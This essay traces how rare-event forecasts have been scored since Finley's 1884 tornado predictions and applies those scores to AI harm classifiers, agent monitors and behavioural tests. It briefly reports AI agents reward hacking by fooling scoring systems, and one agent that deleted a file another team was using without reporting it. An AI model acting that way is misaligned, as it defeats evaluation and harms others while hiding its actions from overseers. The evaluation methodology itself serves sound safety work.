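# Verifying rare-event forecasts since 1884, and what AI safety evaluation can learn from it

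## The tornado forecasts of 1884 and the table behind every later score

Forecast verification is the branch of meteorology that compares forecasts with the weather that followed and scores them. This is fairly easy for common events such as rain but much harder for rare ones such as tornadoes and avalanches, because a forecaster can be right nearly all the time by never warning anybody. Meteorologists began to argue about this in 1884, and *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) found that the field still had no agreed way to score such forecasts. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous behaviour now have a similar problem, because the behaviour is often rare, missing it can have serious consequences, and they usually report the result as a percentage.

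### Finley's programme

The argument began with John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which collected weather reports and issued forecasts before the country had a civilian Weather Bureau. According to *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999), Finley organised more than 2,000 "tornado reporters" east of the Rocky Mountains between 1883 and 1887. He used their observations to draw up charts and guidelines describing the pressure and temperature patterns that typically accompanied tornadoes. This was the first scientific attempt in the United States to anticipate severe local storms.

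Finley made his first experimental tornado prediction on 10 March 1884, according to the magazine Nautilus. He published the results for March, April and May that July, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the fullest account of them. The forecasts covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Finley classified each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes twice a day, using the Signal Corps' 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. surface weather maps. Each forecast normally covered the next eight hours, but in May the morning forecast covered sixteen.

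*Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen's critical study from 1887, quotes a warning that reads "Conditions are favorable for the development of tornadoes", followed by the region. This describes conditions, so it could be true on a day when no tornado came, but Finley scored each call as a forecast of "tornado" or "no tornado". He counted a "tornado" forecast as correct if at least one funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during the valid period. He admitted that some 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so a few tornadoes probably went unrecorded.

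### The four cells and the rates they give

Finley's paper gave counts and percentages by month. Adding the counts for all three months produces a two-by-two table, now usually called a contingency table or, in machine learning, a confusion matrix. Each case in the table is one district during one forecast period.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
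| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A hit is an event the forecaster predicted, and a miss is one the forecaster did not predict. A false alarm is a warning with no event after it. A correct negative is a period when the forecaster correctly predicted no event. Nearly every score that meteorologists have proposed since for yes-or-no forecasts combines the counts of these four outcomes, and the basic scores are simple fractions.

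| Rate | Definition | Finley's value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the event happens | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% | Prevalence |
| Hit rate (H) | Share of events that the forecaster predicted | 28 / 51 = 54.9% | Recall, sensitivity, probability of detection |
| False-alarm rate (F) | Share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly predicted as events | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% | False positive rate |
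| False-alarm ratio | Share of warnings that turned out wrong | 72 / 100 = 72% | One minus precision |
| Accuracy | Share of all forecasts, yes and no together, that were correct | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% | Fraction correct, percentage correct |

The two false-alarm figures are easy to confuse and very far apart. Both start from the same 72 mistaken warnings. The false-alarm rate divides them by all the quiet periods, of which there were thousands, while the false-alarm ratio divides them by the warnings, of which there were a hundred. A farmer in a quiet district would have had a mistaken warning in about one period out of 38. A farmer who had just received a warning had a 72% chance that nothing would come of it. Both descriptions of Finley are accurate, and a reader who sees only one of them gets a poor idea of the forecasts. (The vocabulary does not help. Ebert and Milne list "hit rate"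 among the names in use for accuracy.)

Finley also warned of tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, 100 times against 51. Forecasters of dangerous events often do this, with good reason, since most people think an unpredicted tornado is worse than a false alarm.

### Why "no tornado" scored higher

Finley's forecasts were 96.6% accurate. In August 1884 a letter in *Science*, signed only "G.", objected that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could get fully 95% by predicting no tornadoes all season. In September Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, calculated from Finley's own data that someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right on 2,752 of them, an accuracy of 98.2%, which is higher than Finley's.

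Gilbert called the forecasts "encouraging progress" but objected to the way Finley scored them (text reproduced in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). Finley had given a correct "no tornado" the same credit as a correct "tornado", although tornadoes were highly exceptional in any one district.

The trouble is visible if accuracy is written in terms of the other rates. With p for the base rate,

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

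Accuracy is thus a weighted average of the success rates on tornado periods and quiet periods. The base rate sets the weights, which for Finley are 0.018 for tornado periods and 0.982 for quiet ones. The weighted terms are 0.010 and 0.956, so his correct tornado forecasts contribute one percentage point of his 96.6% accuracy.

If Finley had missed all 51 tornadoes and still issued his 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have been 95.6%. Catching all 51 with the same number of false alarms would have raised it to 97.4%, still below the 98.2% he would have scored by never forecasting a tornado. The gain is less than two percentage points because correct negatives make up most of the total. Writers on machine learning now call this the accuracy paradox.

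A forecaster who issues tornado warnings will be more accurate than one who always forecasts "no tornado" only if more than half of the warnings are right. This is because changing one forecast from "no tornado" to "tornado" gains a correct answer if a tornado comes and loses one if it does not. In the table, hits must therefore outnumber false alarms. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms.

Gilbert wrote that never forecasting a tornado would have scored higher than Finley's forecasts in every period Finley published. That is true for each month as a whole, but Murphy's reconstruction splits May by the length of the forecast and reveals an exception. The eight-hour forecasts that Finley made on May afternoons produced 8 hits and 2 false alarms. They were 98.6% accurate, while never forecasting a tornado would have been 97.5% accurate. Ten warnings is a small set, but it shows that the problem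 was the scoring, not the idea of forecasting tornadoes.

"Right more than half the time" makes little sense as a standard for storm warnings. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it discourages forecasters who want a good score from warning of the events people most need to hear about. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the dispute soon after Gilbert, blamed the averaging. Doolittle thought nothing of value could come from mixing the success rates of such different kinds of prediction, and that Finley had merely provided a striking illustration of "the worthlessness of such computations".

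### Finley was still better than chance

None of this makes the forecasts worthless. Gilbert's other contribution was to ask how many hits a forecaster would get by luck. Take somebody who issues 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, so the expected number of warnings that happen to coincide with one is

100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.8.

Finley made 28 correct tornado forecasts, a little over 15 times as many as expected from a forecaster who warned equally often but at random. A tornado followed 28% of his favourable forecasts and less than 1% of his unfavourable ones. His forecasts therefore had what meteorologists call skill, meaning performance beyond what a stated unskilled forecaster would achieve, in this case the one who warns at random.

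It is less certain how much of the skill came from reading the maps. The season explains almost none of it, because the chance hits, calculated separately for March, April and the two sets of May forecasts, again add up to about 1.8. Geography is harder to rule out, because a forecaster who warned only the districts with the most tornadoes would also beat random warnings, even without a map. Halbert suspects that Finley did no better than a forecaster who relied on past tornado records, but presents this as a guess.

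Accuracy ranked these two forecasters in the wrong order. The one who never predicted a tornado had no hits and no skill, yet scored 1.6 percentage points higher. Gilbert and others soon proposed replacement scores that give no credit for lucky guesses.

### Detectors

Two kinds of measurement in AI safety resemble Finley's. One of them fills the whole table.

A detector is any system that flags an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states as harmful. It may be a classifier, which sorts text into categories, a monitor that watches what an AI agent does, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The detector's flag corresponds to the forecast, and whether the material was harmful corresponds to the weather. A harmful conversation that the detector flags is a hit, and one that it lets through is a miss. A harmless conversation that it flags is a false alarm, and one that it lets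 through is a correct negative. Most detectors judge something that already exists, whereas Finley was forecasting the next eight hours, but the arithmetic is the same.

One example is the classifier that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. It separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts of both kinds, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and its accuracy was 96.2%.

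That is within half a point of Finley's accuracy, but the two figures are not comparable because they come from very different mixes of cases. Anthropic's hit rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy, put into the formula above, imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored only about 27%. In real use, where Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right almost every time. The test accuracy therefore cannot be applied to real traffic. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are more likely to carry over, because neither depends directly on the mix of cases, although both can change if real conversations are harder to judge than artificial ones.

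After Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, benign conversations proved harder to classify, and it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The test result of zero false positives was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier with Finley's false-alarm rate of 2.6% would have had roughly a 12% chance of making no mistakes on them.

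Some detectors do forecast, and evaluating them raises nearly the same problem as in 1884. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict whether an AI agent's current or later actions would break a safety rule. In one of the two settings, the predictions extended as far as the sixth action. Most of the recorded actions were harmless, so the models could be fairly accurate while missing a substantial share of the risky cases. Zhao and colleagues noticed this because they reported recall and precision as well as accuracy, which is roughly what Finley's critics wanted from him.

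### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test is a set of scenarios that evaluators use to measure how often an AI model misbehaves. It estimates a base rate but does not supply the other counts in the table. The equivalent in Finley's 1884 table is the bottom row, which shows 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases.

The security company Gray Swan runs an evaluation of "reward hacking", which means cheating at a task, for example by fooling the scoring system. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

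In this test, the agent's conduct corresponds to the weather, and each run is one occasion on which the agent may behave badly. The test itself contains no forecast. Somebody makes one only when they take the 8.0% or the 0.8% as a prediction of how the model will behave once people are using it.

Whether that is reasonable depends on the scenarios. In 1887, Hazen drew a related distinction between the chance of a tornado on any day of the year and the chance on one of the 50 or so "special days" when tornadoes were very likely. Many behavioural tests use scenarios that resemble those special days, because failure is more likely in them than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that the company picked because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can still compare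 two models on the same hard cases, but it does not measure how often either will fail in an ordinary week.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use. The company took recent real conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write one instead, and counted how often the new reply was bad. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour before release and then compared them with what happened afterwards. Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as 15 or about 7. Some predictions were off by much more. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

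## Correcting for correct guesses made by chance

Most of the scores meteorologists have proposed in place of accuracy start from Gilbert's estimate of 1.8 chance hits. Between 1884 and 1888, Gilbert, Doolittle and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out five scores for tables like Finley's. On Finley's table, these scores range from 0.142 to 0.523.

### Five scores for one table

Gilbert began by leaving out the correct negatives, which had swamped everything else in Finley's percentage. The "ratio of verification" divides the hits by all the occasions on which somebody either forecast a tornado or saw one:

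hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28 / 123 = 0.228.

Gilbert saw at once that this was not good enough, because the value depends on how common the event is. The same formula applied to Finley's "no tornado" forecasts gives 2,680 / 2,775, or 0.966. Gilbert therefore subtracted the expected chance hits from the top and the bottom of the fraction:

(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

This "ratio of success" is the same whichever of the two outcomes counts as the event, and a forecaster who does no better than random warnings scores zero. Gilbert attributed the hits left after the subtraction to "skill in inference", which may be the source of the technical term "skill".

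Peirce published a different answer in *Science* that November. Suppose that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the predictions, and that somebody ignorant makes the rest, calling "tornado" at random with probability r. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and never gives a false alarm. The hit rate and false-alarm rate of the mixture are then

H = i + (1 − i) × r

F = (1 − i) × r

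and subtracting the second from the first leaves H − F = i. Peirce's score is therefore the share of predictions that would have to come from the infallible forecaster to produce the observed table. For Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His results look like those of a man who consulted an oracle on 52% of occasions and on the others warned at random about one time in 18.

Doolittle's first score, presented in December 1884, multiplied the share of warnings that came true (28%) by the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (54.9%). The product is 0.154, and removing chance from it leaves 0.142. Doolittle concluded that 92.3% of Finley's success with tornadoes was skill rather than luck, compared with only 14.7% for the "no tornado" forecasts. The corrected score also equals Peirce's H − F multiplied by the difference between the share of "tornado" forecasts followed by a tornado and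 the share of "no tornado" forecasts followed by one (0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271). Because the formula contains a square, a forecaster who is always wrong also gets a perfect 1, as Doolittle pointed out.

In 1888 Doolittle applied Gilbert's correction to accuracy itself. A random forecaster with 100 warnings would be right on about 1.8 tornado periods and 2,653.8 quiet ones, an accuracy of 94.7%. Finley's 96.6% covers a little over a third of the distance from there to 100%:

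(0.966 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947) ≈ 0.355,

where the last figure comes from the unrounded counts. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for this score. It came up in a critique of Gilbert, whose correction, Doolittle wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent" when applied to mixed percentages like Finley's.

*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) offers a simple check on these scores, which is to toss a coin for each of Finley's tornado warnings and keep the warning only if the coin lands heads. This discards information, so a sensible score should fall. Accuracy instead rises from 96.6% to 97.4%, while Peirce's score halves to 0.261 and Doolittle's corrected accuracy also falls to 0.261.

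### Forgotten, rediscovered and renamed

Meteorologists rarely read these papers in the following decades, and several reinvented the same scores. Paul Heidke published Doolittle's "worthless" score in 1926, and it still carries Heidke's name. In 1949, Palmer and Allen, whose rain forecasts had the same surplus of quiet cases as Finley's tornado forecasts, arrived at Gilbert's uncorrected ratio and called it the threat score. Donaldson and colleagues found it again in 1975 and named it the critical success index. Kuipers introduced something close to Peirce's score in the Netherlands in 1954, and Flueck called the same quantity the "true skill statistic" in 1987, though with a footnote acknowledging Peirce. Murphy, a leading expert on verification, did not know that Doolittle had anticipated Heidke until he researched the history for his 1996 article.

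Statisticians, doctors and computer scientists meanwhile had their own two-by-two tables and their own names. Ebert and Milne list many of the equivalents.

| Score | Finley's value | First worked out by | Later names in meteorology | Names in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.228 | Gilbert, 1884 | Threat score, critical success index | Jaccard index |
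| The same with chance hits removed | 0.216 | Gilbert, 1884 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score | |
| H − F | 0.523 | Peirce, 1884 | Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant, true skill statistic | Youden's J |
| Doolittle's product | 0.142 | Doolittle, 1885 | Squared correlation | Squared Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Accuracy corrected for chance | 0.355 | Doolittle, 1888 | Heidke skill score | Cohen's kappa |

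Two more names from machine learning are simple conversions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-events correctly left alone, which equals (1 + H − F) / 2. For Finley that is 0.761. It ranks any set of forecasters exactly as Peirce's score does, but puts an unskilled one at 0.5, not zero. F1, which combines precision and recall, is a function of the critical success index (CSI):

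F1 = 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI).

Finley's F1 is 0.371. Since one rises whenever the other does, a researcher who reports both has given the same information twice.

The names remain a trap. Schaefer gave the name "Gilbert skill score" to the chance-corrected ratio in 1990, but Stephenson uses it for the uncorrected one, so a reader who looks up Finley's Gilbert skill score may find either 0.216 or 0.228. (Stephenson also prints the Heidke score as 0.365, where Finley's counts give 0.355.)

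For rare events, correcting for chance makes little difference to some of these scores. Only 1.8 of Finley's 28 hits are expected by chance, so subtracting them barely changes Gilbert's ratio. Doswell and colleagues showed in 1990 that as the event gets rarer, the Heidke score approaches 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), which is F1. *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) repeats this result in its short history of the threat score. The two scores are already close for Finley's forecasts, with a Heidke score of 0.355 and an F1 of 0.371. The main disagreement is between these scores and Peirce's.

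Gilbert calculated how many correct guesses to expect by chance from the frequency of tornadoes in the same three months he was scoring. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that the calculation should use the frequency in past years. Murphy agrees that Gilbert's method understates skill, because it gives a forecaster no credit for recognising that a season will be unusually stormy.

### The case for Peirce's score

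Ebert and Milne, philosophers at the University of Stirling, set three requirements and argue that only one of these scores is right for rare and severe events.

A score must first account for chance. Accuracy does not, and neither do the critical success index and F1, at least not by themselves. On any given table, each gives a better-than-random forecaster a higher score than a random one, but the random forecaster's score changes from table to table. An F1 of 0.3 may therefore be good on one table and worse than guessing on another, and the reader has to work out which.

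Their second requirement concerns direction of fit, the philosophical term for which of two things is supposed to match the other. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. A forecaster is in the detective's position, because forecasts should match the weather. A measure of skill should therefore hold the number of tornadoes fixed and assess how well the forecasts matched them.

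Peirce's score takes the weather as given and measures how well the forecasts matched it. The second factor in Doolittle's product does the reverse, measuring how well the weather matched the forecasts. Henry Farquhar complained in 1884 that Doolittle was multiplying two different kinds of thing. Peirce had imagined an omniscient prophet. Doolittle replied that if Peirce had instead imagined an omnipotent djinn who arranged tornadoes to fit the predictions, the same reasoning would have produced the second factor. Doolittle saw nothing wrong with using both. Ebert and Milne think combining them is a mistake, and they find the same mistake in F1, which combines recall with precision.

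They also think the Heidke score defines perfection incoherently. Subtracting the correct forecasts expected by chance leaves Finley with about 52.4 attributable to skill. Peirce's score divides this by the 100.1 that a perfect forecaster of the same weather would have left, giving 0.523. The Heidke score divides it by 147.4, the number Finley would have left if he had still issued 100 warnings and every forecast had been right. But 100 warnings could not all have been right, because there were only 51 tornadoes.

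Finally, they want misses to count for more than false alarms. They compare two forecasters who each have five hits, 500 correct negatives and six errors. Forecaster A has one miss and five false alarms, and B has five misses and one false alarm. The Heidke score is 0.619 for both, while Peirce's score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B. The comparison is imperfect because the two forecast different weather, with six events for A and ten for B. But Peirce's score does penalize misses more than false alarms when events are rare, because each miss lowers the score by one divided by the number of events, and each false alarm lowers it by one divided by the much larger number of non-events.

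Only Peirce's score meets all three requirements, and Ebert and Milne would use accuracy only to break ties. The choice of score affects the days on which a forecasting service would issue warnings. Ebert and Milne look at an avalanche forecasting method that Heierli and colleagues tested in 2004. It finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of those days had one. On Swiss data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. On Scottish data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5.

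The argument from direction of fit seems sound, but it shows only that the share of correct warnings is a poor measure of the forecaster's skill. Somebody who has just received a warning still needs to know the false-alarm ratio. Ebert and Milne say they are discussing the quality of forecasts and not their value to users, so this is a limit on their conclusion more than an error in it.

### What happens to it when events are rare

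In 1990, Doswell and colleagues described a problem with H − F that Ebert and Milne do not cite. When an event is rare, correct negatives are so numerous that F stays close to zero even with many false alarms, so H − F is nearly equal to H. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian weather research group CAWCR, makes the same point about Finley's table, where the score of 0.523 is close to the hit rate of 0.549. Stephenson calls it a weakness of the score that false alarms barely affect it in such a table.

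A hypothetical rival forecaster shows how much this can matter. The rival faces the same 51 tornadoes, predicts 46 of them and gives 600 false alarms.

| | Finley | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 46 |
| False alarms | 72 | 600 |
| Share of warnings that were wrong | 72% | 93% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.523 | 0.684 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.355 | 0.102 |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | 0.071 |

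The rival does much better than Finley on Peirce's score, but Finley scores more than three times as high on the other two. The rival found 18 more tornadoes but also raised 528 more false alarms, about 29 for each extra tornado. That may be worthwhile if a warning means that people spend an hour near a cellar, but not if it means evacuating a city.

It is possible to say exactly when another warning pays. Suppose there are N forecasts and a share p of them concern periods with a tornado. The forecaster is thinking about turning one "no tornado" forecast into a warning, and believes that the probability of a tornado there is q. If the tornado comes, the warning raises H by 1 / (pN). If it does not come, the warning raises F by 1 / ((1 − p)N). The expected change in H − F is

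q / (pN) − (1 − q) / ((1 − p)N),

which is positive whenever q is greater than p. A forecaster who wants a good Peirce score should therefore warn whenever the believed probability exceeds the base rate. For Finley the base rate was 1.8%, and one hit was worth as much as 54 false alarms. To raise accuracy, by contrast, a warning must have a better than even chance of being right. The critical success index lies in between. A similar calculation shows that a further warning would have raised Finley's index if its probability was above about 18.5%.

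Adding warnings at random still lowers Peirce's score, as Stephenson and colleagues note. Tornadoes followed 0.9% of Finley's "no tornado" forecasts, which is below the base rate, so changing a random selection of them to warnings would have reduced his score. Extra warnings must contain some information to raise the score, but for a rare event very little is enough.

Ebert and Milne accept that Peirce's score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and they consider this a merit because a miss is worse than a false alarm. They treat the question of how many false alarms are too many as a separate one, which depends on the event and on whether people keep trusting the forecasts. This answer seems incomplete, because the rate of 54 false alarms to one hit comes entirely from the rarity of tornadoes, not from the damage they do. A harmless event that happened equally often, such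 as a halo round the moon, would get the same rate. Nichols, writing about the Signal Service in 1890, gave a better principle, that the more important the event, the lower the probability that justifies a warning. Applying it requires an estimate of the harm from each kind of error, which no formula containing only the four counts can provide.

Peirce's score is thus a good measure of how well yes-or-no forecasts separate stormy periods from quiet ones, but it is not a good guide to how often to warn.

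### Whether one number can be enough

In 1893 Wladimir Köppen, now better known for his classification of climates, called Gilbert's and Peirce's measures ingenious but one-sided. He wrote that finding a single number for the worth of a prediction was almost as impossible as putting a number on the value of a person or a nation.

He proposed looking at the weather that followed each kind of forecast. If the forecasts mean anything, different forecasts should precede different weather. He tried this on two sets of temperature predictions for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. After month-ahead predictions of warmth, the weather was warm 17% of the time and cold 50%. After month-ahead predictions of cold, it was warm 14% of the time and cold 54%, so the weather was nearly the same after either prediction. With the daily forecasts, warm weather followed 77% of the "warm" forecasts and none of the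 "cold" ones. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

Nearly a century later Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, turned this habit into a method. They start from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which means the frequency of every combination of the two. For Finley this is simply the table of four counts, each divided by 2,803. One can then split the distribution in two ways without losing anything:

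- Start from the forecasts, as Köppen did. Finley warned on 3.6% of occasions. A tornado followed 28% of the warnings and 0.9% of the other forecasts.
- Start from the weather, as Peirce did. Tornadoes came on 1.8% of occasions. Finley had warned of 54.9% of them, and had also warned in 2.6% of the quiet periods.

Either set of three numbers is enough to reconstruct the whole table, apart from its total. Two numbers are not enough, because a two-by-two table with a known total has three quantities free to vary. Every score in this dispute reduces those three quantities to one, and the scores differ mostly in which information they discard. A single score loses more information when there are more categories. Stephenson notes that forecasts of M categories need M² − 1 numbers, so a five-level scale needs 24.

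The total also matters because it shows how uncertain the rates are. Stephenson puts the standard error of Finley's Peirce score at about 0.07, so a range of roughly 0.39 to 0.66 is compatible with the result. The range is this wide despite the 2,803 forecasts because there were only 51 tornadoes.

If one forecaster has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, there is little dispute about which is better. Otherwise, the table alone cannot rank them until somebody decides how many false alarms a hit is worth, as with Finley and the rival with 600 false alarms. Publishing the table gives readers the counts they need to make that decision themselves, rather than leaving them with the weights of whoever chose the score.

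### Scores for AI detectors

AI researchers took their favourite score, F1, from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where a "hit" is a relevant document that the system found. Ebert and Milne quote the computer scientist David Powers, who complained that it had become "virtually impossible" to publish in that field or in language processing without reporting F1. Using F1 made some sense for search, because it ignores the irrelevant documents that a search engine correctly left out, which nobody can usefully count. People who evaluate a detector usually do know how many harmless cases it let through, because they assembled the test set.

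They also choose the base rate, which greatly affects most of the scores. The table below keeps Finley's hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed and changes only the share of cases that are events, from 1.8% to the 50% of a balanced test set.

| Score | 1.8% events | 50% events |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.761 |
| Precision | 0.280 | 0.955 |
| Critical success index (Jaccard) | 0.228 | 0.535 |
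| F1 | 0.371 | 0.697 |
| Heidke (Cohen's kappa) | 0.355 | 0.523 |
| Doolittle's product (squared Matthews) | 0.142 | 0.334 |
| Peirce (Youden's J) | 0.523 | 0.523 |

The forecaster is no better in the second column than in the first. Its F1 of 0.697 on a balanced set is only slightly above the 0.667 that a detector gets there by flagging everything. On Finley's original mix, flagging everything gets 0.036. This illustrates the first of Ebert and Milne's objections and is a good reason not to compare F1 values from test sets with different base rates. Peirce's score does not change, because H and F are the same in both columns.

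The published rates for Anthropic's nuclear classifier imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, and they allow a rough reconstruction of the counts. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the classifier had about 208 hits, 11 misses, 81 correct negatives and no false alarms. That gives a Peirce score of 0.948, a kappa of about 0.91 and an F1 of about 0.97. The F1 is the highest of the three, but flagging all 300 prompts would have given an F1 of 0.84.

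The reported accuracy makes this reconstruction possible. Adding precision to the hit rate and false-alarm rate would not have revealed the mix of positive and negative cases, because a classifier with no false alarms has a precision of 100% at any base rate. Accuracy is a poor measure of a rare-event detector's performance, but it is worth reporting alongside the other rates.

The same example weakens the argument that Peirce's score gives misses their proper weight. Most of these prompts are concerning, so one false alarm lowers the score as much as 2.7 misses. Ebert and Milne concede that the weighting becomes a liability when severe events are common. This seldom happens in weather forecasting, but someone building a test set can make the dangerous cases as common as they like. H − F ranks two classifiers the same way whether dangerous cases are rare or common, which suggests that the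 extra weight on misses never reflected a judgement about harm.

The three rates that Zhao and colleagues reported, recall, precision and accuracy, are normally sufficient. Recall and precision fix the ratio of misses and false alarms to hits, and accuracy then shows how large the errors are as a share of all cases. With Finley's figures the base rate is

(1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision) = 0.034 / 1.863 ≈ 1.8%,

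which is correct. Recall, precision and F1 would not have been enough. F1 follows from the other two, so it adds nothing, and the correct negatives are lost. Without them a reader can calculate neither the false-alarm rate nor Peirce's score.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it can observe. OpenAI's work on it instead multiplies the hit rate by one minus the false-alarm rate, H × (1 − F). Finley would get 0.535, very near his Peirce score, and the two scores always differ by F × (1 − H). Like Peirce's score, the product does not change with the base rate, and it is zero both for a monitor that flags everything and for one that flags nothing.

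The product H(1 − F) does not correct for chance. A monitor that tosses a coin has H and F of 0.5 and scores 0.25. A monitor that catches a fifth of the misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20, even though only its alarms carry information about misbehaviour. Peirce's score is 0 for the first monitor and 0.20 for the second. A reader also cannot recover H and F, or the four counts behind them, from the product alone, so a monitor with a product of 0.25 could be worthless or moderately useful.

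## Giving every unskilled forecaster the same score

OpenAI's product H × (1 − F) ranks a monitor that tosses a coin above one that flags everything, although the flags of both are equally uninformative. In 1992 the meteorologists Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed a standard that excludes such scores. They called a score equitable if it met two requirements, which Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, restate roughly as follows:

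- Equal baseline: everybody who forecasts at random has the same expected score, however often they warn. This includes people who always give the same answer.
- Weighted sum: the score adds up the four counts in the table, each multiplied by a weight, and divides by the total. The weights may depend on the base rate but not on the forecasts.

### Why only H − F is left

For yes-or-no forecasts, these requirements leave room for a single score. Let A be the weight for a hit, B for a false alarm, C for a miss and D for a correct negative, and let p be the base rate. Somebody who always warns has only hits and false alarms, and somebody who never warns has only misses and correct negatives. Setting both of their scores to 0 and a perfect forecaster's score to 1 gives three conditions:

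p × A + (1 − p) × B = 0

p × C + (1 − p) × D = 0

p × A + (1 − p) × D = 1

Now take any forecaster with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. The score per forecast is

p × H × A + (1 − p) × F × B + p × (1 − H) × C + (1 − p) × (1 − F) × D.

The condition for always warning allows (1 − p) × B to be replaced by −p × A, and the condition for never warning allows p × C to be replaced by −(1 − p) × D. Collecting terms leaves

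(H − F) × (p × A + (1 − p) × D),

and the bracket on the right equals 1 because of the condition for a perfect forecaster. The score is therefore H − F, which Peirce had published in 1884. A different zero point or scale only shifts or stretches it. Random warnings catch the same share of events as of non-events on average, so a random forecaster's expected score is also 0.

The three conditions leave one of the four weights free to choose. Gandin and Murphy set the penalties for a miss and a false alarm to 1 each. Hogan and colleagues also give a version that ignores misses and correct negatives. For Finley's base rate, the two sets of weights are as follows:

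| | Equal penalties | Misses and correct negatives ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | +53.96 | +54.96 |
| False alarm | −1 | −1.02 |
| Miss | −1 | 0 |
| Correct negative | +0.02 | 0 |

Finley scores 0.523 in both columns. They agree because the number of tornadoes is fixed, so each additional hit means one fewer miss, and rewarding the hit has the same effect as penalizing the miss. "Equal penalties" is therefore a misleading description, since one more hit still makes up for about 54 false alarms in either column.

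Weather services have to decide which base rate to use in these weights. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, point out that an event with a base rate of 5% has a 21% chance of not happening in 30 forecasts. H then cannot be calculated. They take the base rate from 29 years of rainfall records instead of from the sample. The drawback is that the constant forecasts score exactly 0 only in the long run, not in every sample.

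With three or more categories, the conditions no longer determine a unique score. A three-by-three table has nine weights but only four conditions, one for each constant forecast and one for a perfect forecaster. In 1992 Gerrity suggested a solution for ordered categories, such as dry, light rain and heavy rain. His method splits the scale at each boundary between categories, calculates Peirce's score for each of the resulting two-by-two tables and averages them. If the three categories are equally common, a forecast of light rain on a dry day scores −0.25 and a forecast of heavy rain scores −1. A correct forecast of light rain scores 0.5, and a correct forecast of dry weather or heavy rain scores 1.25.

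### The reason for an equal baseline

Hogan and colleagues argue that the scores guessers get matter, because a score with unequal baselines will sometimes rank a skilled forecaster below a guesser. Suppose that people who warn at random 10% of the time have a lower expected score than people who warn at random 90% of the time. A forecaster who warns 10% of the time with a little skill will beat the first group but may still lose to the second, and could then score higher by guessing as the second group does.

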